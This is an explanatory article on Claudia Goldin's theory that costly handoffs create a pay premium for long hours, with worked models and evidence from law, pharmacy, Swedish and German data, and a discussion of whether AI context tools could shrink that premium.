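# AI, Transferable Client Knowledge and the Pay Premium for Being Hard to Replace

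## The pay premium for being hard to replace

In some professions, a person who works twice as many hours as a colleague earns more than twice as much. The economist Claudia Goldin, who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in economics, traces much of that extra pay to the difficulty of passing work from one person to another. The *irreplaceability premium* is the extra pay a worker gets because no colleague could take over the work without loss. It is substantial in corporate law and finance but close to zero in retail pharmacy, where shared computer records let one pharmacist pick up where another stopped. New artificial intelligence systems can record, search and summarise what a professional knows about a client, so they might make lawyers and bankers easier to replace, as shared records did for pharmacists.

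### What half a week costs a lawyer and a pharmacist

Suppose a corporate lawyer and a pharmacist at a large chain each earn $100,000 a year for full-time work, and each asks to work half the hours. Both spent six or seven years at university to qualify. The lawyer is fifteen years out of law school and is the only person at her firm who knows the history of a client's disputes and which terms its chief executive will never sign. The pharmacist's chain keeps all its customers' prescriptions on file.

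Goldin told Slate (2014) that a chain does just as well with two part-time pharmacists at $50,000 each as with one full-time pharmacist at $100,000, though the magazine's writer thought the cost of benefits would probably leave the part-timers slightly worse off.

Halving the lawyer's hours cuts annual pay from $100,000 to about $40,000. *A Grand Gender Convergence* (Goldin, 2014) used surveys of people who graduated from the University of Michigan Law School between 1982 and 1991. Fifteen years after graduation, those who worked 1% more hours earned about 1.34% more. The percentage rise in earnings that goes with a 1% rise in hours is called the *hours elasticity of earnings*. Pay is proportional to hours when the elasticity is 1, and *nonlinear*, or convex, when it is above 1, so that twice the hours earns more than twice the money. With an elasticity of 1.34, half the hours earns 0.5 to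 the power 1.34, or about 0.395, of full-time pay, which is $39,500. The lawyer's hourly pay has dropped by about a fifth, and that shortfall against similar full-time workers is the *part-time penalty*.

The $40,000 comes from Goldin's comparison of different lawyers, so a particular lawyer who asked for a shorter week might earn a different amount. When she also controlled for years in the current job, years out of work and earlier part-time years, the elasticity fell to 1.16, which would leave the half-time lawyer with $45,000. Long hours also go with ownership. Among those in law firms, 81% of the people who worked 55 hours or more were partners, compared with 31% of those who worked fewer than 35. Five years after graduation, the same people had an elasticity of only 0.76, so the premium emerged later in their careers. That could be because lawyers gather clients over the years, but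 it could equally be because some become partners.

Goldin calls a job *greedy* if it pays disproportionately for long, unpredictable or on-call hours. She told O'Connor (2022), in the Financial Times interview *Claudia Goldin*, that if everyone in a job got $100 an hour, whether they worked 30 hours or 50, men and women in it would have the same hourly pay. In a greedy job, the hourly rate rises with the number of hours worked or depends on which hours they are. Her examples for Gavett (2021), in *The Problem with "Greedy Work"*, were a client who calls at 11 p.m. and a supervisor who wants an employee to give up a vacation day.

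Most people dislike such demands. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, men and women, with and without children, would take large pay cuts to avoid jobs in which the employer controls the schedule. Economists call a pay difference that makes up for an unpleasant feature of a job a *compensating differential*. An employer will pay one only if the unpleasant hours are worth it. At the top of the pay scale they often are, because a company can earn more from one person working 80 hours than from two working 40 when that person's knowledge and relationships are crucial.

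*Substitutability* is how well one worker can do another's work at short notice. A *handoff* passes a client, patient, case or task from one worker to another, and output can be lost through the time it takes, errors or displeased clients. Goldin told Gavett that if only one person can take a client's calls, cover means hiring and training a second person, and perhaps having the two work together for part of the day. In her formal model, workers earn no premium for long hours if they are perfect substitutes and no output is lost in handoffs.

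Goldin does not claim that handoffs explain the whole premium. She could see why a client in the middle of a merger would pay heavily for a lawyer at any hour. But she said in Harvard Magazine's *Reassessing the Gender Wage Gap* that why firms pay this way in other cases was "a question I don't have a particularly good answer to". Five years later she put more weight on prizes such as partnership and tenure. People will work extremely hard for a chance at these when the top post pays far more than the one below it and those who are not promoted must leave. Better records would do little to reduce that part of the premium.

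### Context, the client relationship and judgement

The lawyer in the example is hard to replace for several reasons, and an AI system might remove only one of them.

*Context* is what a worker knows about a particular client, case or project beyond general professional skill, such as earlier disputes, the terms the chief executive refuses, or the reason for an odd clause in a ten-year-old contract. Records can hold the part of this context that somebody writes down, and in pharmacy they now do. Computer systems track customers across pharmacies, insurers and doctors, and according to Goldin, any licensed pharmacist knows a client's needs as well as any other. *A Most Egalitarian Profession*, by Goldin and Katz, lists this kind of technological change as a cause of the smaller part-time penalty, along with the growth of chains and the decline of independent shops.

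The *client relationship* is the client's trust in and attachment to a particular person, and it can persist even when someone else has all the context. In *Claudia Goldin on the Economics of Inequality* (2021), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the host and economist Tyler Cowen suggested to Goldin that handoffs must get harder as skill rises, since pharmacy takes skill but not an extreme amount. Goldin disagreed, saying that training is a smaller obstacle than passing on information "with high levels of fidelity and with trust". A good record provides the fidelity, but it is doubtful that it provides any trust. Goldin had already said that pay becomes more linear when clients themselves see the workers as substitutes.

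Trust can still move between people. Goldin told O'Connor that at the small firm that handles her estate, one lawyer or another seems to be pregnant every year and the others fill in perfectly. She would have qualms about switching firms, but not about switching lawyers within this one. When paediatricians formed group practices, parents and children got to know several of the doctors, so a child was less upset when the doctor from the last visit was off duty. These are anecdotes, and one comes from a client who has spent her career studying substitution. In the paediatric case, though, the attachment moved because families had met the other doctors, which a file could not have done for them.

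Scarce judgement or legal authority can also make someone hard to replace. A colleague may have read every document and got on well with the client and still be a poor substitute. Goldin told Gavett that if hiring one particular lawyer raises the chance of winning, and the sums at stake have grown, a client will pay a tremendous amount more for that lawyer's hours. Authority makes someone hard to replace when the law or an institution gives a power to one named holder. Goldin told Harvard Magazine that nobody would want the American presidency done part-time. Even a fully briefed aide cannot sign a bill in the president's place. Authority only has this effect when few people hold it, so a pharmacist's licence doesn't make them hard to replace, because everyone else on the rota has one. Goldin expects some people to stay on call around the clock whatever happens, including trial lawyers, merger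 bankers, surgeons and many chief executives.

AI affects judgement differently from context. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine document review and has more time to understand a client's objectives, test a strategy and exercise judgement. Her work has become more valuable, and a larger share of it is not captured in a file. AI may become good enough at strategy that clients stop paying for a particular person's strategic advice. Unlike a better handoff, this would threaten the lawyer's job as much as her premium.

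### Why the premium matters for the gap between men and women

Goldin's work on handoffs grew out of her research on the gender pay gap. Among people who took an MBA at the University of Chicago between 1990 and 2006, men and women started on almost identical earnings. The gap was 30 log points after five years and 60 after ten to sixteen years. A *log point* is roughly 1% when the gap is small, but the two measures diverge as the gap grows. Someone 10 log points ahead earns about 10.5% more, while a 60-point gap means that women earned 55% of what men did. Differences in weekly hours accounted for 30% of the later gap, career breaks and job experience for another 30%, and training before graduation, such as finance courses and grades, for 24%.

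The Michigan lawyers followed the same path, with no pay gap at the start and a gap of about 55 log points by year 15. Adjusting for time worked reduced the gap to 22 log points, and also adjusting for absences and job tenure reduced it to 13. The rest could reflect discrimination or something the surveys missed. Goldin has never denied that biased managers exist, but she argues that most of the gap would remain without them.

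The paths diverge because of children. The split typically begins a year or two after people start families, O'Connor writes. Goldin found that women with MBAs and children worked 24% fewer hours a week than men or than women without children. Among the lawyers who worked fewer than 35 hours at year 15, 83% were women, and 85% of those women had children. Working shorter weeks in law and business also lowered these women's hourly pay, which would not have happened in a job with linear pay.

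The same arithmetic applies to couples. Suppose two lawyers can divide 80 hours of paid work between them. Taken at face value, an elasticity of 1.34 means that one of them working 80 hours earns about 2.5 times the pay of a 40-hour week, while both working 40 hours earn twice the pay of a 40-hour week. Sharing the work equally therefore reduces the household's income by about a fifth. Goldin told O'Connor that greedy work is "in some sense" a bribe to couples to give up on an even split. Custom determines which partner steps back, which is why greedy work also upsets the balance in same-sex couples, as she told Gavett, without adding to inequality between men and women.

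Access to long hours may not explain the whole gender wage gap. Checchi, Kreisman and García-Peñalosa (2025), in *The Evolution of Hours Worked and the Gender Wage Gap*, studied Germany, France, the United States and the United Kingdom, and separated part-time and full-time work from jobs with very long hours and potentially unlimited pay. More women entered the long-hours jobs and the wage gap narrowed, but mostly because the unexplained part of the gap shrank, not because of changes in who did which kind of job.

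### The claim about AI in 2026 and the rival expectation

Goldin once wondered whether technology might make it easier for lawyers to hand clients to one another, as it had for health workers. Laëtitia Vitaud made the full claim in 2026 in *AI has an unexpected side effect*, which appeared in Fast Company Middle East and, on 10 June, in her newsletter. She starts from the pharmacy precedent and argues that AI can give any competent professional a client's history, preferences and context, which used to sit in one person's head. In her view, this makes workers better substitutes for one another, makes greedy jobs less so, and shrinks the penalty for reduced availability, with women in law, finance, consulting and medicine gaining the most.

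Her starting point has pay rising a little too steeply with hours. She writes that someone who works 20% more in these jobs might earn 40% more, which implies an elasticity of about 1.8. With Goldin's elasticity of 1.34 for lawyers, 20% more hours goes with about 28% more pay.

A more serious difficulty is that her argument treats two mechanisms as one. The first is a *context tool*, an AI system that records, stores, retrieves and summarises context so that another person or an AI agent can use it. The second is AI that does the work itself, such as contract review or legal research that once took a junior lawyer 60 billable hours. Only the context tool repeats what happened in pharmacy. Automated research reduces billable hours, but it doesn't help a colleague take over a client, and in Gans's example it leaves the lawyer with more of the work that depends on her. A second article, Fast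 Company Middle East's *AI is revealing the hidden flaws in the labor market*, has a similar problem. The hope there is that employers will redesign junior jobs around judgement, relationships and specialised expertise, so that advancement depends less on time served and the premium on constant availability erodes. The premium might erode, but relationships and judgement also make a person hard to replace.

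Vitaud acknowledges some reservations in Fast Company Middle East. Many women work in administration and customer service, where automation is more likely to eliminate their jobs than to free up their evenings. When workers can more easily substitute for one another, firms may ask each of them to take on more work. The technology that lets a colleague stand in for a lawyer also makes that lawyer easier to monitor, compare and dismiss.

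That last worry suggests a rival expectation, that the tools will strengthen employers. This depends on each side's *outside option*, meaning what a worker or an employer would have if the two parted. If only one lawyer knows a client's context, the firm would struggle without her, so it pays to keep her. Once a context tool has captured what she knows, the firm loses less when she goes, and she can't demand as much to stay. A version of this has already happened in China. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes a gaming media company in Shandong where, after an employee resigned, an AI model built on his working habits and conversations answered his colleagues' questions. *Colleague Skill* (Jiang) reports that young Chinese workers were already uneasy about their jobs when an open-source project that supposedly distils co-workers' skills into downloadable form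 went viral among them. These cases are evidence of workers' fears, but not yet of any effect on wages.

The gains could also go to a few stars. When Cowen raised the question of scale with Goldin on Conversations with Tyler, she agreed that finance is scalable, whereas the world's best dentist can treat only so many patients. If a context tool lets a famous partner's juniors handle everything except the decisive meetings, the partner can take on more clients under her own name, and law becomes more like finance. This is conjecture, but it assumes only the winner-take-all pay that Goldin already sees in law.

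Goldin is not very worried about workers' bargaining power. She told Cowen that a small amount of redundancy is enough for flexibility, and that it need not make professionals so interchangeable that they drive down their own pay. But in 2014 she also wrote that people who do not value flexibility would probably lose when its price fell, and a tool that opens every lawyer's files to every other lawyer creates much more than a small amount of redundancy. A fall in the elasticity to 1 would not show who had gained, because it could result from the half-time lawyer's pay rising from $40,000 to $50,000 or from the full-time lawyer's pay falling from $100,000 to $80,000.

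## How costly handoffs produce a premium for long hours

The link between handoffs and pay fits into one equation, which Goldin published in 2014. She measures working time as a fraction of full time, λ (lambda), so λ is 1 for a full-time worker and 0.5 for someone on half time. In a year, a full-time worker produces output worth k dollars. Anyone whose working time falls to a threshold λ* or below it loses a share δ (delta) of what they would otherwise produce. A worker's output, Q, is then:

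Q = λk, if λ is above λ*

Q = λk(1 − δ), if λ is at or below λ*

If employers pay workers what they produce, the equation also gives their pay. Above the threshold, pay is proportional to time. Below it, the worker loses a share δ of her pay for every hour, including those she would have worked anyway.

The loss δ is the handoff cost as a share of output. It includes losses from what colleagues don't know about an absent worker's clients and from what she misses when colleagues exchange information in meetings and chance conversations. Goldin also lets λ stand for *which* hours a person works, so a lawyer who works a full week but never answers the phone after six may also fall below the threshold. The sudden drop at λ* is a simplification, since most clients probably lose patience gradually.

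### Why hourly pay rises with hours

Within a single job, the equation gives a drop at the threshold and straight lines on either side. The rest of the curve comes from workers choosing among jobs. Goldin imagines three jobs. Job 1 has the highest k and the highest δ, job 2 has less of both, and a "reservation" job has the lowest k and no handoff cost. People who work the longest hours choose job 1 because they get its high k and avoid its penalty. People who want somewhat fewer hours would lose too much there, so they choose job 2, and those who want the fewest hours take the reservation job. The best available hourly rate therefore rises with hours from one job to the next, which makes pay across the three jobs convex.

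The pattern requires that no job is best at every number of hours, because otherwise nobody would move between jobs. Job 1 must pay less than job 2 after both penalties, and job 2 after its penalty must pay less than the reservation job.

Goldin gives the example of three people with the same law degree: a partner at a large firm, a company's general counsel with fewer and more flexible hours, and a lawyer at a small firm that allows short hours without penalty. Her Michigan data roughly fit this pattern. Among lawyers in firms fifteen years after graduation, those who worked 55 hours or more were in firms with a median of 135 lawyers and spent 29% of their time on Fortune 500 companies. Those who worked fewer than 35 hours were in firms with a median of 30 lawyers and spent 18% of their time on such clients. The two groups were therefore often doing different jobs, so a comparison of their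 pay reflects both the difference in k and the cost of handoffs.

### A half-time worker before and after a better handoff

Suppose a worker can choose between a greedy job, in which k is $200,000, δ is 0.4 and the threshold is 75% of full time, and a linear job, in which k is $150,000 and handoffs cost nothing. A full-time worker chooses the greedy job and earns $200,000.

A half-time worker would earn 0.5 × $200,000 × 0.6 = $60,000 in the greedy job and 0.5 × $150,000 = $75,000 in the linear job, so she takes the linear job. Her part-time penalty is 25%, because half of the greedy job's full-time pay would be $100,000. Between her and the full-time worker in the greedy job, the hours elasticity of earnings is about 1.42, slightly above Goldin's estimate of 1.34 for lawyers.

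The true handoff cost in the greedy job is 40%, but nobody in this example pays it, because everyone who would has moved to the linear job. A survey of earnings would show only the 25% and would not reveal how abruptly earnings fall. Someone who works 76% of full time earns $152,000 in the greedy job, while someone who works 75% does best by taking the linear job, which pays $112,500.

Now suppose that a context tool cuts δ to 0.1. Half-time work in the greedy job then pays 0.5 × $200,000 × 0.9, or $90,000. The half-timer moves back to the greedy job, earns $15,000 more than before, and has a part-time penalty of 10%. The elasticity falls to about 1.15. The full-timer still produces $200,000, because she never fell below the threshold and so never had the loss that the tool reduces. The penalty shrinks only because the half-timer's pay rises.

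A weaker tool might not change pay. If δ falls only to 0.3, half-time work in the greedy job pays $70,000, which is still less than $75,000, so the half-timer stays in her current job and every wage in the example stays the same. The tool affects pay only once δ is below 0.25. Firms could therefore improve handoffs for years before pay statistics showed any effect.

An AI context tool can only remove the part of δ that comes from missing context. Suppose 30 of the 40 percentage points come from colleagues who don't know the client's history and 10 come from clients who want their own lawyer. A perfect context tool then lowers δ to 0.1, and the half-timer gets her $90,000. If the shares are reversed, the same tool leaves δ at 0.3 and she gets nothing.

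The handoff cost can differ even within one occupation. Goldin cites Mary Blair-Loy's research on stockbrokers, in which information systems made brokers at discount firms better substitutes for one another. Traditional brokers had more control over their schedules in principle, but their clients demanded more of their time.

### The market price of flexibility

The example took the pay in both jobs as given. In a labour market, pay also depends on how many people want flexible work and how many firms can offer it cheaply. Goldin and Katz account for this in *A Most Egalitarian Profession* with a model borrowed from the economist Sherwin Rosen, who formalised an idea of Adam Smith's. Rosen's model has clean jobs and dirty jobs. Williams (2015), in her lecture notes *Equalizing wage differentials*, describes each job as a tied sale, in which the worker sells her labour and at the same time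 buys the job's working conditions.

Goldin and Katz apply the model of extra pay for dirty jobs to inflexible hours. An inflexible job pays more than a flexible one for the same amount of work, and the difference, ΔW, is the price of flexibility. Each worker has some amount of extra pay, Z, that would just make up for inflexible hours, and she takes the inflexible job if ΔW is more than Z. Each firm would lose some amount of output, B, by making a job flexible. It offers flexible work if ΔW is more than B, because it then saves more on pay than it loses in output. In the half-time example, B is 0.5 × $200,000 × 0.4, or $40,000 a year, for the greedy employer, and a context tool lowers it.

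The price settles where the share of workers who want flexible jobs equals the share of firms that offer them:

1 − G(ΔW) = F(ΔW)

G(ΔW) is the share of workers whose Z is below ΔW, and F(ΔW) is the share of firms whose B is below it.

As an invented example, let Z be spread evenly among workers between zero and $40,000 a year, and B evenly among firms over the same range. The price is then $20,000, at which half the workers want flexible jobs and half the firms offer them. Context tools might halve every firm's cost, so that B runs from zero to $20,000. Alternatively, newcomers who would each give up between $40,000 and $60,000 for flexible hours might join the occupation and make up a third of the enlarged workforce.

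| | Price of flexibility | Share of jobs that are flexible | Share of the original workers in flexible jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Firms' costs halve | $13,300 | 67% | 67% |
| Newcomers want flexibility | $24,000 | 60% | 40% |

Flexible jobs become more common both when they get cheaper to provide and when more people want them, so counting part-timers would not reveal which had happened. The price of flexibility would reveal it, because it falls in the first case and rises in the second. More of the original workers also take flexible jobs when provision gets cheaper, whereas some of them leave those jobs when newcomers outbid them.

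Goldin and Katz assume that women will on average pay more for flexibility than men. A fall in firms' costs should then raise women's pay relative to men's, and an influx of women should lower it. They built the model to find out which of these changes had transformed pharmacy. But one change can also cause the other. In *The Cost of Workplace Flexibility for High-Powered Professionals* (2011), they had traced the growth of flexible work partly to outside changes, such as the shift to corporate ownership, and partly to the growing number of women. If employers reorganise work because so many staff want flexible hours, the influx itself lowers B, and the price could move either way.

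### Why some people lose when flexibility gets cheaper

In the table's starting position, a worker who would accept inflexible hours for an extra $5,000 gets $20,000, because firms must pay enough to attract the last worker they need, who wants almost $20,000. Williams calls the excess, here $15,000, a rent. When firms' costs halve, they need fewer inflexible workers. The last worker they need now minds inflexible hours less, so the premium drops to $13,300 for everyone. Each worker who stays in an inflexible job loses about $6,700 of premium and gets nothing in exchange.

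Rents exist because workers differ in how much they dislike inflexible hours. If they all disliked them equally, the premium would exactly make up for the dislike and no worker would have a rent to lose. *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets* (Rosen 1996) emphasises the matching of particular workers with particular firms. Because of this matching, the people in inflexible jobs are the ones who mind them least, so their premium is a poor measure of how much they dislike their hours.

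The worker's loss is relative to flexible workers. The market condition determines the gap between the two wages but not their level, so the gap could also close because flexible pay rises. This happened in the half-time example, where the full-timer kept her $200,000. But that result depended on k staying fixed. Once the tool has cut δ to 0.1, the greedy job pays better than the linear one at every number of hours, so everyone in the linear job would want to switch. If they did, the supply of corporate legal work would rise and its price would fall, unless clients bought much more of it. The full-timer's k would fall with the price. She would earn less because of competition from people whom the handoff cost used to keep out.

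How much is at stake depends on how much pay workers would give up for better working arrangements. *Valuing alternative work arrangements*, an experiment checked against a nationally representative survey, found that the great majority would give up nothing to choose their days, times or number of hours, though a minority would give up a lot. The average worker would give up 20% of wages to avoid a schedule that the employer sets at a week's notice, mostly because workers dislike evening and weekend work, and 8% to work from home.

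If most people don't mind a fixed weekday schedule, employers can fill ordinary inflexible jobs without paying much extra. The premium should be large where almost every firm in an occupation finds flexibility costly, because some firms must then hire people who strongly dislike inflexible schedules. It should also be large where an inflexible job takes up evenings and weekends. Corporate law plausibly fits both descriptions, although the experiment studied workers in general and lawyers may have unusual preferences.

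Wage data give mixed support to the theory of compensating differentials. Williams describes a 1977 study by Robert Lucas in which repetitive jobs paid more, as the theory implies, but physically demanding jobs generally paid less. A 1980 review by Charles Brown found "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions". The usual explanation is that more able workers give up some of the pay they could earn in exchange for better conditions, which hides the premium for bad conditions.

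With long hours, the bias could easily go the other way. If the most productive lawyers also choose the longest hours, they would earn more per hour even if δ were zero, and ignoring this would mean mistaking talent for a handoff cost. Goldin reduces the problem by comparing people from one law school at the same career stage and controlling for their grades. She can't remove it, because after fifteen years of practice lawyers differ in ways that law school grades don't predict.

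### What a lower handoff cost would leave in place

Both models rest on assumptions that AI could make false. The most important is that k is fixed. A context tool changes δ, but AI that does part of the work changes k and can have the opposite effect on the part-time penalty. Suppose AI research tools raise k in the greedy job from $200,000 to $300,000 and leave δ at 0.4. The half-timer now earns more in the greedy job, where she makes 0.5 × $300,000 × 0.6, or $90,000, the same as with the context tool. But the full-timer earns $300,000, so the part-time penalty rises from 25% to 40%.

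Or suppose that AI makes the work so cheap that k falls to $160,000. The half-timer stays in the linear job on $75,000, and the penalty drops to about 6% with no improvement in handoffs or raise for part-timers. A shrinking penalty is therefore weak evidence of cheaper handoffs if full-time pay has fallen.

The models also assume enough competition to make pay equal output. After the context tool arrives, the half-timer produces $90,000 in the greedy job and could earn $75,000 elsewhere. If several firms bid for her, she gets the $90,000. If only one firm has such a job, it could hire her for slightly more than $75,000 and keep almost all of the tool's benefit. Goldin's equation also leaves out bargaining, so it cannot show a tool lowering the full-timer's pay by making her easier to replace while k stays the same.

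People also cannot always move freely between jobs. Williams recounts that Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets found doctors earned about 32% more than dentists, whose training they thought similar. Differences in training, risk and prestige could not explain the whole gap, and they attributed the rest mainly to the American Medical Association's limits on the number of doctors. Part of a law partner's pay could likewise come from a limit on the number of partners, and better records would not reduce that part.

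Some causes of a long-hours premium have nothing to do with handoffs. One is the promotion contest for partnerships and top posts, which Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analyzed in a 1981 paper. Another is screening. Goldin notes that other economists have asked whether firms use long-hours jobs to sort their staff and so offer too few short-hours jobs. A firm that can't observe commitment directly might treat a 70-hour week as a sign of it, even if its associates could hand off every file perfectly.

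Ownership is a third factor. *A Most Egalitarian Profession* describes pharmacy owners as residual claimants, who keep whatever is left after the business has paid everyone else. Owners of small practices also tend to work longer hours because a hired manager has less reason than the owner to look after the business, which economists call an agency problem.

Ownership income can reproduce the numbers in the half-time example without any handoff cost. Suppose every lawyer at a firm produces $150,000 a year pro rata and δ is zero. Those who work more than three-quarters time become partners and each receive another $50,000 from the firm's profits. A full-timer earns $200,000 and a half-timer earns $75,000, the same as before the context tool, so the part-time penalty is again 25% and the elasticity 1.42. But a context tool would not raise this half-timer's pay, because her clients already lose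 nothing when a colleague takes over. To earn more per hour, she would need a share of the profits.

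## Pay statistics and natural experiments on replaceable workers

Handoff costs, talent and a share of the firm's profits can each make hourly pay rise with hours, so an earnings curve alone cannot show which of them is responsible. Economists have therefore looked for other evidence of how easily one worker can take over from another. Goldin used official descriptions of occupations, a team in Sweden counted each worker's colleagues in the same occupation, and a team with German records followed small firms after an employee suddenly died.

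### Goldin's comparison of 95 occupations

Most of the pay gap between men and women arises within occupations. Goldin calculated that paying men and women equally within each of 469 American occupations would remove 58% to 68% of the adjusted gap among full-time college graduates, depending on the weights. Spreading men and women evenly across occupations would remove the rest. She therefore asked why the gap is much wider in some occupations than in others.

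She used 2009 to 2011 data from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, to study the roughly 95 occupations in which men earn the most. For each one she estimated the hours elasticity and the gap between men's and women's earnings, after adjusting for age, race, education and time worked. Both estimates cover only college graduates who worked at least 35 hours a week and 40 weeks a year.

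Occupations with higher elasticities tended to have wider gender pay gaps. The elasticity was above 1 in law and in almost half of the business occupations, but among the science and technology occupations only for actuaries. Women in business occupations earned about 23 log points less than similar men, compared with 10 in science and technology.

To find out whether substitutability explained this, Goldin used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. She chose five characteristics that should make it hard for colleagues to cover for one another, and standardized each to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

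| Characteristic | Technology and science | Business | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict deadlines | −0.49 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 1.51 |
| Contact with other people | −0.84 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Building and keeping up working relationships | −0.61 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Setting one's own tasks and priorities | −0.52 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 1.22 |
| Freedom to make decisions | −0.46 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

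Goldin averaged the five scores for each occupation and compared the average with the gender pay gap. Across 89 occupations the correlation was −0.46, with women earning less relative to men where the scores were higher. The scores accounted for 21% of the variation in the gap. Each extra point on the average was associated with a gap about 6 log points wider.

Business occupations average about 0.84 points more on the five characteristics than technology and science occupations, which by this estimate should widen the gap by 5 log points. The gap is actually about 12.5 log points wider in business, so the five characteristics account for roughly two-fifths of the difference.

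A cross-section of this kind compares different occupations at one moment, so it can't show what would happen to pay if the work in an occupation became easier to hand over. Strict deadlines might raise pay for long hours because they make colleagues poor substitutes, or because people dislike working under them. Business also differs from science in other ways that could widen the gap, including the size of the rewards at the top.

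The health occupations don't fit the pattern well. They score higher than business on contact with other people and much higher on freedom to make decisions, yet their hours elasticities are among the smallest. Goldin names pharmacy as an important outlier and says that leaving out the health group hardly changes the result. Health workers may have found ways, not recorded in O*NET, to hand over patients despite close contact and wide discretion. If so, a description of the work is a poor guide to how hard it is to hand over.

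She also had some freedom in choosing the measures. From the 98 characteristics in the two categories she used, she kept the five that seemed most relevant to her model. She left out others, such as working in a team, because team members can either replace one another or depend on one another. That is a sensible reason, but a different set of five could have given a different correlation.

Goldin tested one rival explanation for the small gap in technology, that the weakest women leave the field and so drop out of the data. But women with technology degrees were 2 percentage points more likely to be in work than other women graduates.

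### What a career break costs

Data on individual careers avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare people with the same degree. The Chicago MBA figures come from a survey of about 2,500 graduates by Goldin, Marianne Bertrand and Lawrence Katz, who could account for 84% of the 60-point gap ten to sixteen years after graduation.

The women had spent only about a year out of work in total by then. About two-thirds of the penalty for interruptions came from taking any time out, and the length of the break mattered much less. Few corporations offered part-time work. About 23% of the women worked part-time, and more than half of those were self-employed.

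An earlier study by Goldin and Katz estimated how much less Harvard College graduates from around 1990 earned fifteen years after graduating if they had spent 18 months out of work. The loss was 41% for people with an MBA, 29% for those with a law degree or a PhD, and 15% for doctors. Doctors lost pay in proportion to the time they missed, while any break at all greatly reduced MBAs' pay.

Rusty skills don't easily explain an abrupt loss, since skills presumably fade gradually. Goldin's threshold model fits better. A banker who leaves for six months may have lost all her clients to colleagues and missed the conversations that keep people informed. But she may also have lost her place in line for promotion, or her employer may take the break as a sign that she isn't committed. Each of these would produce a sudden drop, but better records would help only with the lost clients and missed conversations.

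People whose careers are already going badly may be more likely to take breaks, which would exaggerate the penalty. Goldin reports some evidence against this among MBA mothers. Those with high-earning husbands were less likely than the others to be working, but they had not started out with lower pay, shorter hours or worse grades, and if anything had started out ahead.

### Swedish jobs with few substitutes

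The O*NET scores describe whole occupations. Azmat, Hensvik and Rosenqvist (2025), in *Workplace Presenteeism, Job Substitutability, and Gender Inequality*, measured substitutability job by job. They used Swedish registers, which record each worker's workplace and occupation, to count how many other people at the same workplace did the same kind of work. They called a job *unique* if it had fewer than six such substitutes. An office secretary at a workplace with five secretaries has four substitutes and therefore a unique job. By this definition, about a fifth of jobs are unique.

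The 2020 working paper by Azmat and colleagues covers almost 10 million yearly observations of men in the private sector between 1997 and 2013. Men in unique jobs earned about 8% more than other men. The premium grew to 19 log points when Azmat and colleagues compared men within the same workplace, because unique jobs are often in small workplaces that pay everyone less. It fell to 3% once they also allowed for the usual pay in each occupation, and to 2.3% after they adjusted for age, schooling and children.

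Most of the raw premium therefore comes from the kind of work people do. A small company might have one accountant and twenty drivers, and the accountant would earn more than the drivers even if the company employed five other accountants. The 2.3% is a better estimate of the premium for being the only person in a job. Pay also rose faster with age in unique jobs, and workers in them were slightly less likely to be out of work a year later.

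Azmat and colleagues studied whether having children pushes women out of unique jobs. They followed 51,729 couples whose first child was born between 1999 and 2007. For each year from five years before the birth to fourteen years after, they gave each parent a 1 for a unique job and a 0 otherwise, and subtracted the mother's score from the father's. They compared each year's gap with the gap in the year before the birth, adjusting for the calendar year, the couple's starting position and differences in age and schooling.

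This design, called an event study, removes the effect of anything about a couple that stays the same over time. It assumes that couples don't time a birth according to how their jobs would have diverged anyway. The gap barely moved before the birth, which is consistent with that assumption. Three years after the birth, it had widened by 3.4 percentage points in the father's favour, and after about fifteen years by 6 points.

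Managers account for some of the effect, which was smaller but still sizeable without them. It also appeared in couples who had worked in the same occupation two years before the birth, so it doesn't simply come from women starting out in occupations where jobs become less unique with age.

It is harder to establish why mothers leave. Azmat and colleagues point to unpredictable absences, such as days at home with a sick child, which the average Swedish mother takes twice as often as the average father. They measured absence among private-sector fathers of young children by the state benefit that replaces lost earnings on those days. For every 10,000 kronor (roughly $1,200) of benefit in a year, fathers in ordinary jobs earned 2.5% less and fathers in unique jobs 3.9% less. Absence seems to reduce pay more in jobs where nobody can step in.

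But the extra penalty is small compared with the premium. Without such absences, these fathers earned about 3.2% more in a unique job. At 1.4% for every 10,000 kronor, the extra penalty would cancel that premium only if a father claimed about 23,000 kronor in a year, far more than he would receive for the average father's two and a half days. The benefit also rises with pay up to a ceiling, which probably makes the penalty look smaller than it is.

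A further comparison supports Azmat and colleagues' explanation. They estimated for each occupation whether unique jobs still paid better for workers who were often absent. In occupations where they did not, mothers moved out of unique jobs much more after the birth than in other occupations, and the pay gap within couples grew more. Mothers seem to respond to the pay they would lose by being absent.

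The effect on pay is nevertheless tiny if the premium is 2% or 3%. A 6-percentage-point gap in unique jobs, multiplied by a 3% premium, lowers women's average pay relative to men's by less than 0.2%. Even the 19-point premium would lower it by only about 1%, compared with a raw gender pay gap in Sweden of 11.3% in 2017. By Azmat and colleagues' own figures, almost all of the divergence between mothers' and fathers' pay has other causes, although they consider the premiums highly consequential for it.

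The premium could look small because the measure is flawed. It counts colleagues with the same job title, who may know nothing about the client. A corporate lawyer who alone understands a client's disputes would count as replaceable if 250 other lawyers worked on her floor. A village's only pharmacist would count as unique even if any licensed locum could take over the next day. Putting workers in the wrong group in this way would make the measured premium smaller than the true reward for being hard to replace.

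### What happens to co-workers' pay after a sudden death

If a firm could immediately replace any employee by hiring from outside, losing one would not affect what it pays the others. People usually leave jobs for reasons connected with the firm or their pay, so comparing firms after ordinary resignations would be misleading. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) avoided this problem in *How Substitutable Are Workers?* by studying employee deaths.

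The study used German social security records to identify about 34,000 deaths of full-time employees under 65 in firms with between 3 and 30 full-time staff. It excluded anyone who had been in hospital or had a long spell of sick leave in the previous five years, so that most of the deaths would have been unexpected. It matched each person who died with a living worker of the same age, sex and education on similar pay, in a firm of the same size with similar average pay. Wages at the two groups of firms had followed the same path before the death.

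A year after the death, the firms were still a third of a worker short on average, although they had hired more people than the comparison firms. The co-workers' pay rose by about €187 in that year, or 0.7%, and they became slightly more likely to stay. Over five years, the total increase for all co-workers came to €4,241, about 13% of the deceased worker's annual earnings.

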